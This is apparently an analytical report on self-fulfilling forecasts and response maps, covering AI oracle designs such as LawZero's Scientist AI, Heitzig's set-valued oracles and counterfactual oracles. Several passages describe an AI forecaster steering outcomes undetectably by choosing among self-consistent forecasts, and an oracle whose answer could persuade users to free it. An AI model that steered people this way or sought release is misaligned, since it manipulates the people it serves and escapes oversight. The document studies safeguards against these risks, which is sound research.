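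The list of temperatures does not show which path the world will take. The IPCC says it does not assess how likely the individual scenarios are. According to Hausfather, the designers of the new set assign no probabilities either, and they warn against treating even their medium scenario, which keeps the policies of 2025 in place, as the most likely one. This omission can mislead readers. Hausfather estimates that today's policies lead to about 1.7°C less warming than the old top scenario, but that real progress in cutting emissions probably accounts for only about 0.7°C of the difference. The remaining 1°C or so exists because the old scenario was a worst case that was never particularly likely. A reader who took it for the expected course would have overestimated warming by that amount before any policy changed, and could not have found the mistake from the list of temperatures.

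Governments that jointly control emissions can use the list as it stands, since they are choosing between its entries. But a city deciding how high to build a sea wall has almost no influence on global emissions and has to build for one height, so it needs to know how likely each path is. If a forecaster published those probabilities, they would be a forecast of what governments will do, which governments could read and react to.

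## The case for keeping the map inside the system

For readers who need a single figure, such as the city with its sea wall, a forecaster could work out the response map in private and use it to choose which figure to publish. But if several figures would each come true if published, she would also be choosing privately between the futures they lead to. Some designers of AI forecasting systems accept the private map but want a trained model to fill it in and a fixed rule that people can inspect to decide what to release.

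Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give an example of how much a forecaster can influence an outcome by choosing among self-consistent forecasts. A number moves up or down by one each day. If the forecaster announces a chance between 1/4 and 3/4 that it will rise, that becomes the true chance, so every forecast in that range is self-consistent. A forecaster who wants the number to reach 100 can announce 3/4 on days when it is below 100 and 1/4 on days when it is above. From below 100, the number then climbs by half a point a day on average until it hovers around 100, and every forecast is correct.

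### A model for the map and a rule for the release

The paper is about the Scientist AI, which the AI safety organisation LawZero is developing. Its core is the Predictor, a neural network that estimates Q(y | x), the probability that a statement y is true given x. The designers want it to approximate the probability that Bayes' rule gives from a broad prior and a fixed body of data. It must also answer questions about its own influence, such as how likely y is if the system releases the prediction q.

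These questions treat the release of a figure as an intervention, so the figure can change the Predictor's estimates of later events but not earlier ones. Asking the question for many values of q gives an estimate of the response map. Each question has a definite answer even when no self-consistent figure exists, so circularity arises only when someone chooses a figure to release.

Nothing that happens after a release may influence the training of the Predictor behind it. The designers may not reward the Predictor for the effects of its published figures, or keep whichever saved version had the best effects. They may add later observations to a larger dataset, but only to train a new Predictor. These rules are meant to avoid the problem in the bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues. A self-consistent forecast p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at 10% and at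 90%, but 0.24 at 60%. Training a model on the outcomes of its own forecasts would therefore favour the two extremes, with equally good scores for a very likely run and a very unlikely one.

The choice of figure falls to the Scaffold, the program code around the Predictor. It looks for a q that meets the consistency condition

q = Q(y | x, do(released prediction = q)),

which is f(q) = q with the Predictor's estimate in place of the true map. Released figures have a fixed number of binary digits, so for a single question the Scaffold could simply try them all. With eight digits, there are 255 values between 0 and 1.

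If no value meets the condition, the Scaffold can release one that approximately minimises the gap |f(q) − q|. In the traffic example, the gap is 0.8 − q for figures up to 0.5 and q − 0.2 for figures above it:

| Released figure | Chance of a jam | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.504 | 0.2 | 0.304 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

A Scaffold that takes the strict minimum announces 0.5. Drivers then stay on the main road, which jams on 80% of evenings, so the gap is 0.3. Just above 0.5, drivers divert and the road jams on 20% of evenings, so the gap approaches 0.3 without reaching it. At 129/256 (about 0.504), the next figure with eight binary digits, the gap is only 0.004 larger than at 0.5. Bengio and colleagues ask only for an approximate minimum, so either figure would do, and the designers need a further rule to choose between a mostly jammed road and a mostly clear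 one. Both figures are also about 30 percentage points off, which drivers cannot see from the number.

### Rules that people can inspect

Bengio and colleagues require every choice the Scaffold makes to follow explicit, audited criteria. For example, the Scaffold may favour the candidate with the smallest gap or the one with the lowest predicted chance of a specified harm. If the harm is a bank run and the three self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%, the second criterion selects 10%.

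*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an earlier overview of the same project, suggests a choice that ignores consequences, such as the prediction that "commits the least about the future". If this means the figure nearest to one half, the newspaper publishes 60%, and a run is six times as likely as under the harm criterion. Minimising the gap can lead to the same figure by accident. None of the three forecasts is a multiple of 1/256, so a Scaffold with eight binary digits has to round them, and 154/256, or about 60%, then has the smallest gap. An auditor could confirm that the Scaffold had followed any one of these rules, but that would not settle which rule the newspaper should use.

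The Scaffold also has a guardrail that withholds the chosen figure if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm, log(p/(1 − p)), by at least a set limit compared with releasing nothing. Suppose the chance of a run is 25% if the newspaper prints nothing. Releasing 60% raises the log-odds by 1.5 and releasing 90% raises them by 3.3, so a limit of 1 blocks both. If the Scaffold has already chosen 60% under the rule that ignores consequences, the newspaper prints nothing, although the 10% forecast would have passed the check and made a run less likely. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious option, but for a newspaper that may stop being true once readers notice that it withholds forecasts when the news is bad.

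Both the choice and the guardrail rely on the Predictor's map, so dangerous figures could pass both if the Predictor understated certain harms. The design is much less complete on how to get an accurate map than on how to use one. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training producing such a dangerous Predictor is at most the largest share of dangerous Predictors among untrained ones with similar loss, multiplied by the largest factor by which training can raise that share. They argue that both numbers are small, because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and nothing in the training rewards coordination. But they concede that nobody can compute either number directly in practice. Fornasiere and colleagues call it an open problem to ensure that the model answers questions about hypothetical releases accurately.

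### The smallest set that stays true

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects to picking a single number because a capable system could learn to exploit whatever rule it uses to choose among self-consistent numbers. Heitzig proposes that the system instead report a set of probabilities, defined so that the system has no choice to make. Heitzig accepts that forecasts have influence, since people ask for them in order to act on them.

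The construction takes the response map as given and extends it from numbers to sets. The extended map f(C) is the chance of the event after the system announces the set C. When C has one member, f(C) is the same as the ordinary response map. When C is empty, f(C) is the chance of the event after the system refuses to answer, which Heitzig calls the baseline.

A natural first requirement is that f(C) should lie in C. This is too weak, because the full range from 0 to 1 always passes, and so does each self-consistent number on its own, which brings back the problem of choosing. Heitzig therefore also considers readers who narrow the answer down. Someone who hears "10% to 40%" may settle on 10% and act on that. The set must equal the collection of outcomes that all its possible narrowings would produce:

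C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

Every value in C then results from some reading of C, and no reading leads to a value outside C. Enlarging C can only add outcomes to the right-hand side, so, by the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a smallest solution exists even if people's reactions jump. One can build this solution from the empty set. The first step adds the baseline, the second adds the outcome of announcing the baseline, and later steps add the reactions to every combination of values found so far. Sometimes the process reaches the solution only in the limit.

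In the traffic example, suppose that drivers who hear no forecast stay on the main road, so the baseline chance of a jam is 0.8. Announcing 0.8 makes them divert, which lowers the chance to 0.2, so the set must include both figures. If drivers who hear both either all stay or all divert, no other probability arises, and the smallest set is {0.2, 0.8}. Reporting this set is correct, whereas every single-number forecast was off by at least 0.3. But drivers learn only that the chance of a jam is either 20% or 80%.

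### How the baseline decides the answer

Heitzig's main example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors read the answer too, and a confident one brings in money and effort. After the announcement of a single number p, the chance of success is

g(p) = p − (25/36)(3p + 1)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9).

The self-consistent numbers are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The middle one is unstable, like the 60% forecast of a bank run, and repeated revision leads away from it to 0.1 or 0.9. With no answer, the chance of success is 0.4. A wide range unsettles the founder and pulls the outcome back towards this baseline. For a set with midpoint m and width w, the chance is

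f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

Announcing the baseline of 0.4 produces a chance of 0.31, and announcing 0.31 produces 0.23. The sequence continues down towards 0.1 and never gets near 0.8 or 0.9. The smallest set therefore runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, with isolated values up to 0.40. Heitzig finds this awkward to report and also considers a version that allows only intervals, which gives 0.10 to 0.40.

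Heitzig proves that, under two main conditions, the interval always runs from the baseline to the equilibrium that repeated revision would reach from there. The reaction to single numbers must rise smoothly, and the reaction to any range must fall within the span of reactions to the individual numbers in it. The startup example breaks the second condition because of the pull towards 0.4. The result still holds, because the reaction to every range inside 0.10 to 0.40 is a weighted average of two numbers, 0.4 and one between 0.10 and 0.31.

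Moving the baseline, and the pull towards it, changes the answer as follows:

| Chance with no answer | Reported interval | Chance after the report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 0.79 | 0.10 to 0.79 | 0.53 |
| 0.81 | 0.81 to 0.90 | 0.86 |

The second and third startups are almost equally promising before anyone asks for a forecast, yet their reported intervals do not overlap. A small error in estimating the baseline could therefore reverse the message. The baseline also reflects how investors react to silence, which they may read as a bad sign.

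Heitzig defends leaving out 0.8 and 0.9 because a founder who starts from 0.4 would not reach them. That holds if she keeps revising, but announcing 0.9 once would take her there immediately. The rule does not favor success or failure, but it still affects the startup's chances. In the first row, asking the question cuts the chance of success from 0.40 to 0.22.

A more even-handed version takes the smallest set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent number. It reports 0.10 to 0.90, after which the startup has a 41% chance. Heitzig calls the choice between the versions a real modelling decision, and here it nearly doubles the founder's chances. The system no longer makes that decision, but its designers do. (Listing every outcome that any answer could produce would avoid the decision, but Heitzig rejects this as almost uninformative.)

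Heitzig suggests the smallest set as a tie-breaking rule for the Scaffold of Bengio and colleagues, but notes that their Scaffold releases one output rather than a set. The rule also needs a much larger map, because the Predictor would have to predict what follows each possible interval, not just each possible number. In whole percentages, there are 101 possible numbers and 5,151 possible intervals.

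### Asking as if nobody will read the answer

An older proposal needs only one entry of the map. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an oracle, an AI system that only answers questions. They assume that some answer would persuade its users to set it free. In their design, a random event occasionally erases the answer before anyone reads it, and an automatic system rewards the oracle for accuracy once the outcome is known. The oracle gets no reward when people read the answer, so it gains nothing from influencing them. Its best policy is to report what it would expect if nobody read the answer.

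*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this as two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they do not. The reward depends only on the second copy, so the system has no incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on 26 fictional companies. A small neural network predicted each company's profit and learned only from answers that were erased before anyone read them. If people saw the prediction, the profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would have made 6, the correct answer is 6 if nobody reads it, but publishing that answer raises the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on erased answers but never reached zero on published ones. The self-consistent forecast for this company would have been 10.5,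 since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

The unread answer, meaning the probability of the outcome if nobody reads the forecast, is the baseline in Heitzig's construction or close to it. For the startup it is 0.4, but the chance falls to 0.31 once the founder reads that figure. For the traffic service it is 0.8, but drivers divert once they read it. Heitzig objects that this answer describes the wrong world, because the person who asked for it has read it.

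Heitzig also attributes this kind of question to Fornasiere and colleagues, but they ask what would happen if the system answered q, for different values of q, which covers the whole map. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier paper on the Scientist AI, is closer to Heitzig's target. It suggests asking for the probability of an event assuming that the system immediately deletes its output. A second copy of the system would then judge whether revealing the answer could cause harm.

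A defender of the unread answer can reply that a good warning describes an outcome that its readers then avoid. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about questions on future risks, where the ideal answer is a self-defeating prophecy. If the traffic service announces "80% if nobody hears this forecast", the statement remains true after drivers leave the main road. The defender can also cite Zezulka and Genin's objection that a self-consistent forecast can come true and still fail at its purpose.

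This reply is convincing for a single decision-maker who controls the response and knows what the alternatives would lead to. It is weaker when many people read the same forecast. A driver who hears "80% chance of a jam if nobody hears this" knows that everybody has heard it, and wants to know how likely a jam is now. The founder has to plan for investors who have read the answer. Zezulka and Genin's own proposal would give decision-makers a figure for each option, rather than a single figure that assumes nobody reads the forecast.

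The design also has practical drawbacks, because the oracle learns only when the operators act without its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a treatment works is useful only if doctors test the treatment even when the oracle's answer has been erased. A health agency would have to go without some epidemic warnings and let events run their course. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids this by placing the erasures in the world model that the system uses for planning, but the answers are then only as good as that model.

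Erased answers can also leak. Rubi and Johannes, in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, expect operators who lose an answer to ask again in other words. They point out that a second oracle can also bring back the self-consistent forecast. Suppose two firms each own such an oracle, and investors who don't see one prediction read the other. In the company example, each oracle then expects a profit of 4.2 plus 60% of the other's prediction. The only answers that fit are 10.5 and 10.5, the self-consistent forecast the design was meant to avoid.

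Asking about a world without oracles would prevent this, but such a world may be too unlike the real one for the answer to be useful. Rubi and Johannes suggest asking instead what would happen if a much simpler oracle had given its own fixed answer. The result is a different entry of the map, and people still have to choose the simple oracle.

### Secrecy and discretion

Keeping the map private harms readers most when the rule for choosing the figure has its own purpose. Zezulka and Genin illustrate this with an invented case. Modellers want to narrow the gap between women's and men's chances of finding work. They know that caseworkers in Graz reserve training places for people at moderate risk of long-term unemployment, so they label more of the city's unemployed women as moderate risks. This works until the caseworkers notice the shift in scores. Exploiting the response map then changes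 it, because the caseworkers suspect that the scores are too low and reserve the places for low-risk workers, who are more often men.

A Scaffold that prefers less harmful figures risks the same reaction, but the risk depends on whether the figures are true. A depositor who discovers that the newspaper chose 10% over 90% to protect the bank still has no reason to disbelieve the 10%. In the traffic example, no figure is true, so a service that announces 0.504 instead of 0.5 to clear the road does much the same as the modellers in Graz, and drivers who found out might stop diverting.

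Leaving the choice to the trained model is worse, because nobody could tell from its record that it was steering. The forecaster who moves a number to 100, for example, never makes an incorrect forecast. With a written rule, an auditor can rerun the Scaffold on the same Predictor and check which figure it releases, and critics can dispute the rule before anyone uses it. That is a good reason to separate the rule from the model, even if people disagree about whether the newspaper should publish 10% or 60%.

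But the separation provides these advantages even without secrecy. The same Scaffold could print all three self-consistent forecasts, or the whole map, beside the figure it selects. An argument for withholding them has to rest on how readers would react to the longer report, which a map of reactions to single figures does not cover.

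## Whether a published map becomes a forecast about itself

Suppose the traffic service publishes its whole response map but announces no forecast. The first row gives a 0.8 chance of a jam if the service announces a chance of 0.5 or less, and the second gives a 0.2 chance if it announces more. Drivers know how they react to a single number, but they don't have one. Half of them stay on the main road and half divert, and the chance of a jam is 0.5, which appears in neither row.

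Both rows may still be true, because they describe evenings when the service announces a number. But this evening the service has published the table instead, so the table leaves out the one case that drivers care about. A sceptic can therefore argue that publishing the map does not avoid the original problem, because people react to the map too, and the forecaster again has to work out what will happen once they have read it.

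### The row for the table itself

The objection applies to every published table. The following derivation is original to this report and needs only the definition of a response map. Let m be a table that lists possible announcements and the chance of a jam after each, and let R(m) be the chance of a jam if the service publishes m.

1. Publishing m is an announcement, so on that evening the chance of a jam is R(m).
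2. If m has no row for its own publication, it omits the case that holds, even if all its rows are true.
3. Suppose the service adds the row "if we publish this table, the chance is r". Drivers read r along with everything else. Call the enlarged table m_r. The new row is true only if r = R(m_r).
4. If the other rows stay fixed, R(m_r) depends only on r. Call it φ(r). The condition is then φ(r) = r, which is the condition for a self-consistent forecast, with φ in place of f.

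How serious this problem is depends on φ. If drivers skip to the new row and treat r like any other number, φ is the same as f, and no r is correct. If the readers are depositors who treat r as they would a newspaper's forecast of a bank run, there may be three correct values and no basis for choosing among them. But if drivers ignore the new row and split as before, φ(r) is 0.5 for every r, and the service can print 0.5. The argument therefore proves that the service faces the old equation again, but not that the equation has no solution.

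The service might try to avoid the equation by publishing a second table that describes the first. The second table repeats the two rows and adds a third, "if we publish the first two rows alone, the chance is 0.5". This is true, but no row gives the chance when drivers read all three. Adding a fourth row for the three-row table leaves the four-row table without a row. Even an endless table, with a row for every table in this sequence, would have no row for itself.

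### More maps than announcements

The sceptic can also make a counting argument. Suppose the service has three possible announcements, and a map records only whether a jam is likely or unlikely after each. There are 2³ = 8 such maps, so if each announcement stands for one map, the service cannot announce the other five. If it added the eight maps to its list, it would have 11 possible announcements, and there would then be 2¹¹ = 2,048 maps.

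Having infinitely many announcements does not help either, by an argument from the mathematician Georg Cantor. Suppose each announcement a stands for a map m_a. Define a new map g whose entry in the row for each a is the opposite of m_a's entry there, so if m_a has "likely", g has "unlikely". Then g differs from each m_a in the row for a, so no announcement stands for g.

*Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) derives Cantor's result from a more general theorem by William Lawvere. If a set of announcements contained every map from itself to the outcomes, then any rule that maps outcomes to outcomes would leave at least one outcome unchanged. The rule that swaps "likely" and "unlikely" changes both, so no such set exists.

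The service needs to announce only the true map, and Cantor's argument doesn't show that this map is among those left out, so counting alone doesn't show that the service must fail. Whether the true map is left out depends on the readers. The missing map g is the response map of people who look up the row for the announcement they are reading and then bring about the opposite. (This observation is also original.) The true map is always missing for such readers, but the service may be able to announce it for readers who ignore that row.

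A service that prints three rows can have the same problem as one that tries to list everything, because Cantor's argument uses only one row of each map m_a, the row for a itself. The phrase "if we publish this table" is enough to create such a row.

Continuity weakens the counting argument further. If outcomes are probabilities, the natural swap replaces p with 1 − p, which leaves 0.5 unchanged. Every continuous rule on the interval from 0 to 1 leaves some point unchanged, by the same theorem that Grunberg and Modigliani used, so Lawvere's theorem no longer rules out a complete set. Garrabrant left open whether a space of announcements could contain every continuous map of itself. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) describes later work by McCallum, who found an obstruction to constructing such a space directly. McCallum's alternative uses two notions of nearness on the same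 set of points. A forecaster publishing one table does not need to resolve this question.

### Devices that do the opposite

Since the 1960s, philosophers have discussed readers who defy predictions about themselves, mostly to find out whether a deterministic world must be predictable. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) reduces the problem to a predictor that prints 0 or 1 and a person or machine that sees the number and then chooses 0 or 1. The prediction is correct if it matches the choice. Because the chooser always picks the other number, a correct prediction P would have to equal not-P, which is impossible.

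More knowledge does not help the predictor. Suppose it prints 0 whenever it finds no correct answer. It can then work out that the chooser will take 1, but if it printed 1, the chooser would take 0. An observer outside the universe could predict the choice, since the chooser would never see that prediction.

The predictor in this story has a true response map: if it prints 0, the chooser takes 1, and if it prints 1, the chooser takes 0. So a conditional report can be right where every plain prediction is wrong. It is unclear whether the report would stay right if the predictor printed it, because the simple chooser, like the drivers, has no rule for reading a table. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, imagines a more capable creature that falsifies any revealed prediction "whatever form the prediction takes".

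Applying this idea to tables is again an original step. Suppose the two-row map lists 1 as the creature's choice after it sees the number 0, and the creature reads the map and then sees 0. It can make the map false only by taking 0, which makes the plain prediction true, so it cannot defy both. But if it cares more about defying the map, it can wait for the number, look up the matching row, and do the opposite. The row that applies will then be false, whichever of the four possible two-row maps the predictor prints.

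Few people are this stubborn. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that a person may go against a prediction only under certain conditions, such as when he learns that the predictor is trying to manipulate him, or when the prediction rests on a biological or social influence he would rather not follow. As long as those conditions did not arise, a table could include a row that correctly predicts what happens if the table is published. Drivers might accept a traffic table from a service they trust, but defy the same table if they suspected the service of using it to steer them.

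Alvin Goldman suggested in 1968 that someone might read a complete "book of life" about himself, including his reading of the book, without making it false. Rummens and Cuypers accept that such a book is possible, but call its existence a "quirky exception". They argue that every situation created by reading it would need a solution, which the laws of nature do not guarantee. In terms of tables, the book needs a correct row for its own publication on every page. The traffic service needs only one such row, but that row is not guaranteed to exist either.

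### Listing what drivers do

The service can avoid rows about announcements altogether. Suppose the chance of a jam is 0.2 + 0.6s when a share s of drivers stays on the main road. A response-conditional forecast could then have these rows:

| Share of drivers who stay | Chance of a jam |
|---|---|
| All | 0.8 |
| Half | 0.5 |
| None | 0.2 |

The response map now has a row for 0.5, which was missing. The service doesn't need another row for the effect of publishing the table, because publication affects the jam only by changing the share of drivers who stay, and the formula covers every share. This argument depends on the condition in Theorem 1 of Boeken and colleagues that readers affect the outcome only through the listed responses.

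A driver who wants to prove this table wrong will find it difficult. He can persuade everyone to stay or everyone to divert, but the table has a row for each case, and that row will still be right. To falsify the row for "none", he would have to cause a jam in a way the table doesn't list, such as leaving a lorry across the main road after everyone else has diverted. In general, someone who reads a table and does the opposite can make it wrong only if he finds a response it leaves out.

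The table avoids circularity because it does not predict how many drivers will stay. If the service adds "we expect 40% of drivers to stay", that forecast may change the share it predicts. The same problem arises within central banks' interest-rate projections. Defiant drivers could make any forecast wrong by all staying when the predicted share is half or less and all diverting when it is more. Even if the added forecast was wrong, the table would still give the right chance of a jam for whatever share resulted.

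### A map for the person who makes the announcement

A response map can also stay true if the people whose reactions it describes never see it. Ismael points out that a predictor has no special difficulty predicting a defiant device when somebody else gives the device a prediction. The difficulty arises when the device receives the predictor's own answer, because the predictor must then predict what it will predict. Dorst likewise notes in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that a perfect predictor and a defiant device can coexist as long as nobody gives the device the prediction.

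The traffic service could therefore show its map privately to a road authority, which then chooses a number to announce. The rows are about the authority's announcement, so the map needs no row for itself. Bengio and colleagues divide the work in the same way between their Predictor and Scaffold.

The map stays accurate even if the authority defies the service. If the authority announces 0.7 out of spite, drivers divert and the chance of a jam is 0.2, as the map shows. But if the service also told the authority which number the authority would announce, a spiteful authority could make that prediction false by announcing a different one. Ismael recommends much the same approach to people who forecast their own futures. They should treat their decision as a free variable and ask what would follow from each option, though Ismael adds that this is a little too simple.

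The arrangement can fail if drivers see the map before they hear the number. Suppose half of them still follow the number, staying at 0.5 or less and diverting above it. The other half look up the row for that number and divert if the entry is above 0.5. When half of all drivers stay, the chance of a jam is 0.5, as in the formula above. This invented example gives the following results:

| Number announced | Entry printed in that row | Chance of a jam |
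|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 0.5 or less | 0.8 |
| 0.5 or less | Above 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Above 0.5 | 0.5 or less | 0.5 |
| Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | 0.2 |

The row for low numbers now has no correct entry, since a printed figure above 0.5 produces a chance of exactly 0.5, and a lower one produces 0.8. The row for high numbers has one correct entry, 0.5. The map that was correct while it was kept private, with entries of 0.8 and 0.2, would be wrong in both rows if published. The drivers cause this because they have read what other drivers tend to do and want to avoid them, not because they are trying to defy anybody.

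This reply therefore works for a map that only the announcer sees, but it doesn't justify publishing one. A defiant reader with a leaked copy could do worse than these drivers. The authority would also need to check that drivers' reactions hadn't changed merely because they knew it had a map.

### When drivers react gradually

A published map can be correct even about the effects of its own publication if people react gradually to tables, as many do to numbers. Suppose the number-followers behave as in the last example, but the share of table-readers who divert equals the entry in the relevant row. Let x be the entry for low numbers and y the entry for high ones. After a low number, all the number-followers and a share 1 − x of the table-readers stay, so the chance of a jam is 0.8 − 0.3x. After a high number, the only people who stay are a share 1 − y of the table-readers, so the chance is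 0.5 − 0.3y.

Both entries are correct if x = 0.8 − 0.3x and y = 0.5 − 0.3y, which gives about 0.62 and 0.38. If the service publishes these figures, the row for whichever kind of number it then announces will be correct. Before publication, the two chances were 0.8 and 0.2, so publishing the map has weakened the dependence it describes. The map would have been wrong if the service had measured those earlier chances and published them unchanged.

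The proof that gives a self-consistent number also works for larger tables. This extension is original, but it applies the 1954 argument directly. A table with ten entries, each between 0 and 1, is a point in a ten-dimensional cube. The outcomes that would follow in its ten cases, once people had read the table, form another point in the cube. If these outcomes vary continuously with the table's entries, Brouwer's theorem guarantees that at least one table matches the outcomes that would follow. One of the ten entries may be for publishing the table and doing nothing else.

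All the limits of the 1954 argument also apply to a published map. More than one map may be correct, and the service must know how people would react to a map. This is much harder to know than how they react to a single number, because the service may have announced "0.6" many times but never published this particular map.

Defiance does not always break the proof. Suppose a crowd reads an entry r about its own behaviour and then brings about the event with probability 1 − r. The only correct entry is 0.5. A more determined reader always brings about the event if r is 0.5 or less, and always prevents it otherwise. No entry is correct for him, because his reaction jumps at 0.5. One reader of Garrabrant's post made a similar point about Matching Pennies, a game in which one player tries to match the other's coin and the other tries to avoid a match. Perfect play against a known chance of heads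 switches abruptly when that chance passes one half, so players who must react continuously cannot play perfectly.

A random entry might seem to help against the determined reader. *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* (Sam Eisenstat, 2017) starts from the fact that no computable function can reproduce every computable function, one for each index. This follows from Cantor's construction, because a program could look up its own entry and return something different. A reflective oracle is an idealised machine that answers questions about whether a program returns 1 with more than a given probability. If the probability exactly equals the given value, the oracle may answer at random.

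Suppose a program asks such a machine whether the program will return 1 more than half the time, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the machine answers yes or no with equal chance, the program returns 1 exactly half the time, so the machine was allowed to answer at random. The traffic service could also toss a coin to choose between "likely" and "unlikely" in the row for its own table. But defiant drivers would still make the printed word false every evening, so the row would be right only on average, like the randomised forecasts discussed earlier.

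### Reporting every possible reaction

The service could list everything that might happen instead of pairing outcomes with announcements. Heitzig considers and rejects this idea. Let J be the set of all chances that could follow any answer, where answers include sets of numbers and a refusal to answer. J requires no choice, and it must contain the true chance even if someone is determined to defy the forecast, because any chance that follows the announcement of J is by definition in J.

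Heitzig gives two objections to J. First, J contains every set that meets the stronger requirement discussed earlier, that each value in the set must follow from some way of reading the set. J is therefore at least as vague as any of those sets, and often much vaguer. Second, J usually fails that requirement itself, because some of its values could follow only from answers the oracle did not give.

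With a few extra assumptions, the traffic example shows the second problem. Assume drivers stay if they hear nothing or only figures up to 0.5, divert if they hear only higher figures, and split if they hear some of each. Assume also that if every figure they hear is above 0.95, they avoid the whole district and the chance of a jam falls to 0.05. Then J is {0.05, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8}. But when the service announces J, drivers hear no figure above 0.95. Whichever figures in J they act on, the resulting chance is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, so a chance of 0.05 could only result from a different announcement.

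Heitzig's smallest self-consistent set avoids this mistake. Here it is {0.2, 0.5, 0.8}, which includes the 0.5 missing from the original two-row table. It needs no row for its own publication because it lists outcomes without assigning them to announcements. Drivers therefore cannot learn from it which announcement leads to which outcome, which the response map was supposed to show. For the stubborn chooser of Rummens and Cuypers, the smallest set is {0, 1}, which is correct but rules nothing out.

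## What data can reveal about announcements never made

A map, published or private, needs a figure in every row, but each occasion provides evidence about only the row for the forecast that was announced. If the traffic service announces a 0.3 chance of a jam, nobody can observe what would have happened that evening after an announcement of 0.7. Perdomo shows that such a record is enough for a forecaster who wants forecasts that are correct on average, because she only has to be right about the announcements she makes. To report the map, she also has to be right about the announcements she doesn't make.

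Collecting data from more evenings may not help, because the service calculated its past announcements from facts that also affect traffic directly, such as the concert calendar. Its records therefore mix the effect of the announcements with the effect of those facts. *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift* (2025) explains that such "what if" questions are hard because the data never include the outcomes of the alternatives. Assumptions about causes have to take the place of those outcomes.

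### Why a perfect record is not enough

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, worked out when past data are enough to determine the effect of a prediction. The quantity they want is

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

the expected outcome Y in a case with features x if someone sets the prediction to ŷ. For a fixed x, this is the response map. They assume that predictions leave the features unchanged and that a model affects the outcome only through the predictions it issues. The quantity is *identified* if the data and the assumptions together leave only one possible answer. Otherwise even unlimited data would not determine it.

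Two lines of algebra show how identification can fail. Suppose the service announces a delay of ŷ minutes when x thousand people attend a concert, and some drivers stay at home if they hear a high figure:

delay = 3x − 0.5ŷ

ŷ = 2x

Substituting the second line into the first gives a delay of 2x minutes, exactly as announced. The service has found the self-consistent forecast for every concert, and its record is perfect. But other explanations fit the record equally well. For a concert with 10,000 visitors, they imply these delays:

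| Explanation | Formula | Delay if the service announces 20 minutes | Delay if it announces 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| High forecasts reduce delays | 3x − 0.5ŷ | 20 | 25 |
| Forecasts have no effect | 2x | 20 | 20 |
| Forecasts fulfil themselves | ŷ | 20 | 10 |

The service has always announced 20 minutes for such a concert, so its records cannot show which explanation is true. Any formula ax + bŷ with a + 2b = 2 fits them perfectly. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove more generally that if a predictor always gives the same prediction for the same features, and predictions have some effect, one cannot identify that effect from the data without further assumptions.

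### The cost of changing the forecast

Suppose the service overlooks its own influence and learns from its records that the delay is 2x. This rule works until the service changes its forecasts. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues bound the resulting error when the outcome is some function of the features plus α times the prediction. Let d² be the average squared difference between the old and new predictions. The extra loss then lies between

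(μ/2) α²d² and (γ/2) α²d²,

where μ and γ are lower and upper limits on the curvature of the loss function. Squared error has a constant curvature of 2, so in that case the extra loss is exactly α²d².

In the concert example, α is −0.5. The bound assumes a positive α, but the sign doesn't matter because α is squared. If the service adds 10 minutes to every forecast, d² is 100 and the extra squared error is 0.25 × 100 = 25, so the rule is off by 5 minutes. The actual delay falls to 2x − 5 because the higher forecasts keep more drivers at home. Adding 20 minutes would double the error to 10 minutes and quadruple the squared error.

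Small changes are therefore much safer than large ones. But the service cannot use the bound to decide how small a change should be, because it cannot determine α from its records.

### Three ways to separate a forecast from its causes

The announcement's effect on delay can be identified if the features do not fully determine the prediction. The most direct way to achieve this is to add a random number of minutes to each forecast. Concerts of the same size then get different announcements, and any systematic difference in delay must come from the announcement. The data still cover only the announcements that the random process can produce. If the service adds noise of up to 5 minutes to a forecast of 20, the data show what happens when it announces between 15 and 25 minutes, but not when it announces 60.

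Some systems already add noise to their predictions to protect people's privacy. Randomising predictions to learn their effects is harder to justify. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that a lender would have to assign interest rates at random, which regulation does not currently allow. Random warnings of a bank run would be even harder to justify.

A complicated predictor can also separate the forecast's effect from that of concert size, without any randomness. Suppose the service announces 2x + 0.1x² instead of 2x, and the delay becomes 2x − 0.05x². If the direct effect of concert size on delay is a straight line, the curve can only come from the forecast. Dividing −0.05 by 0.1 then gives the forecast's correct effect, −0.5. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call a predictor overparameterised if it is more complex than the true relation between features and outcome, as modern machine learning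 models often are. But the method depends entirely on the direct effect being a straight line. If the forecast had no effect and the direct effect of concert size was itself 2x − 0.05x², the records would look identical, and the service would wrongly attribute the curve to the forecast.

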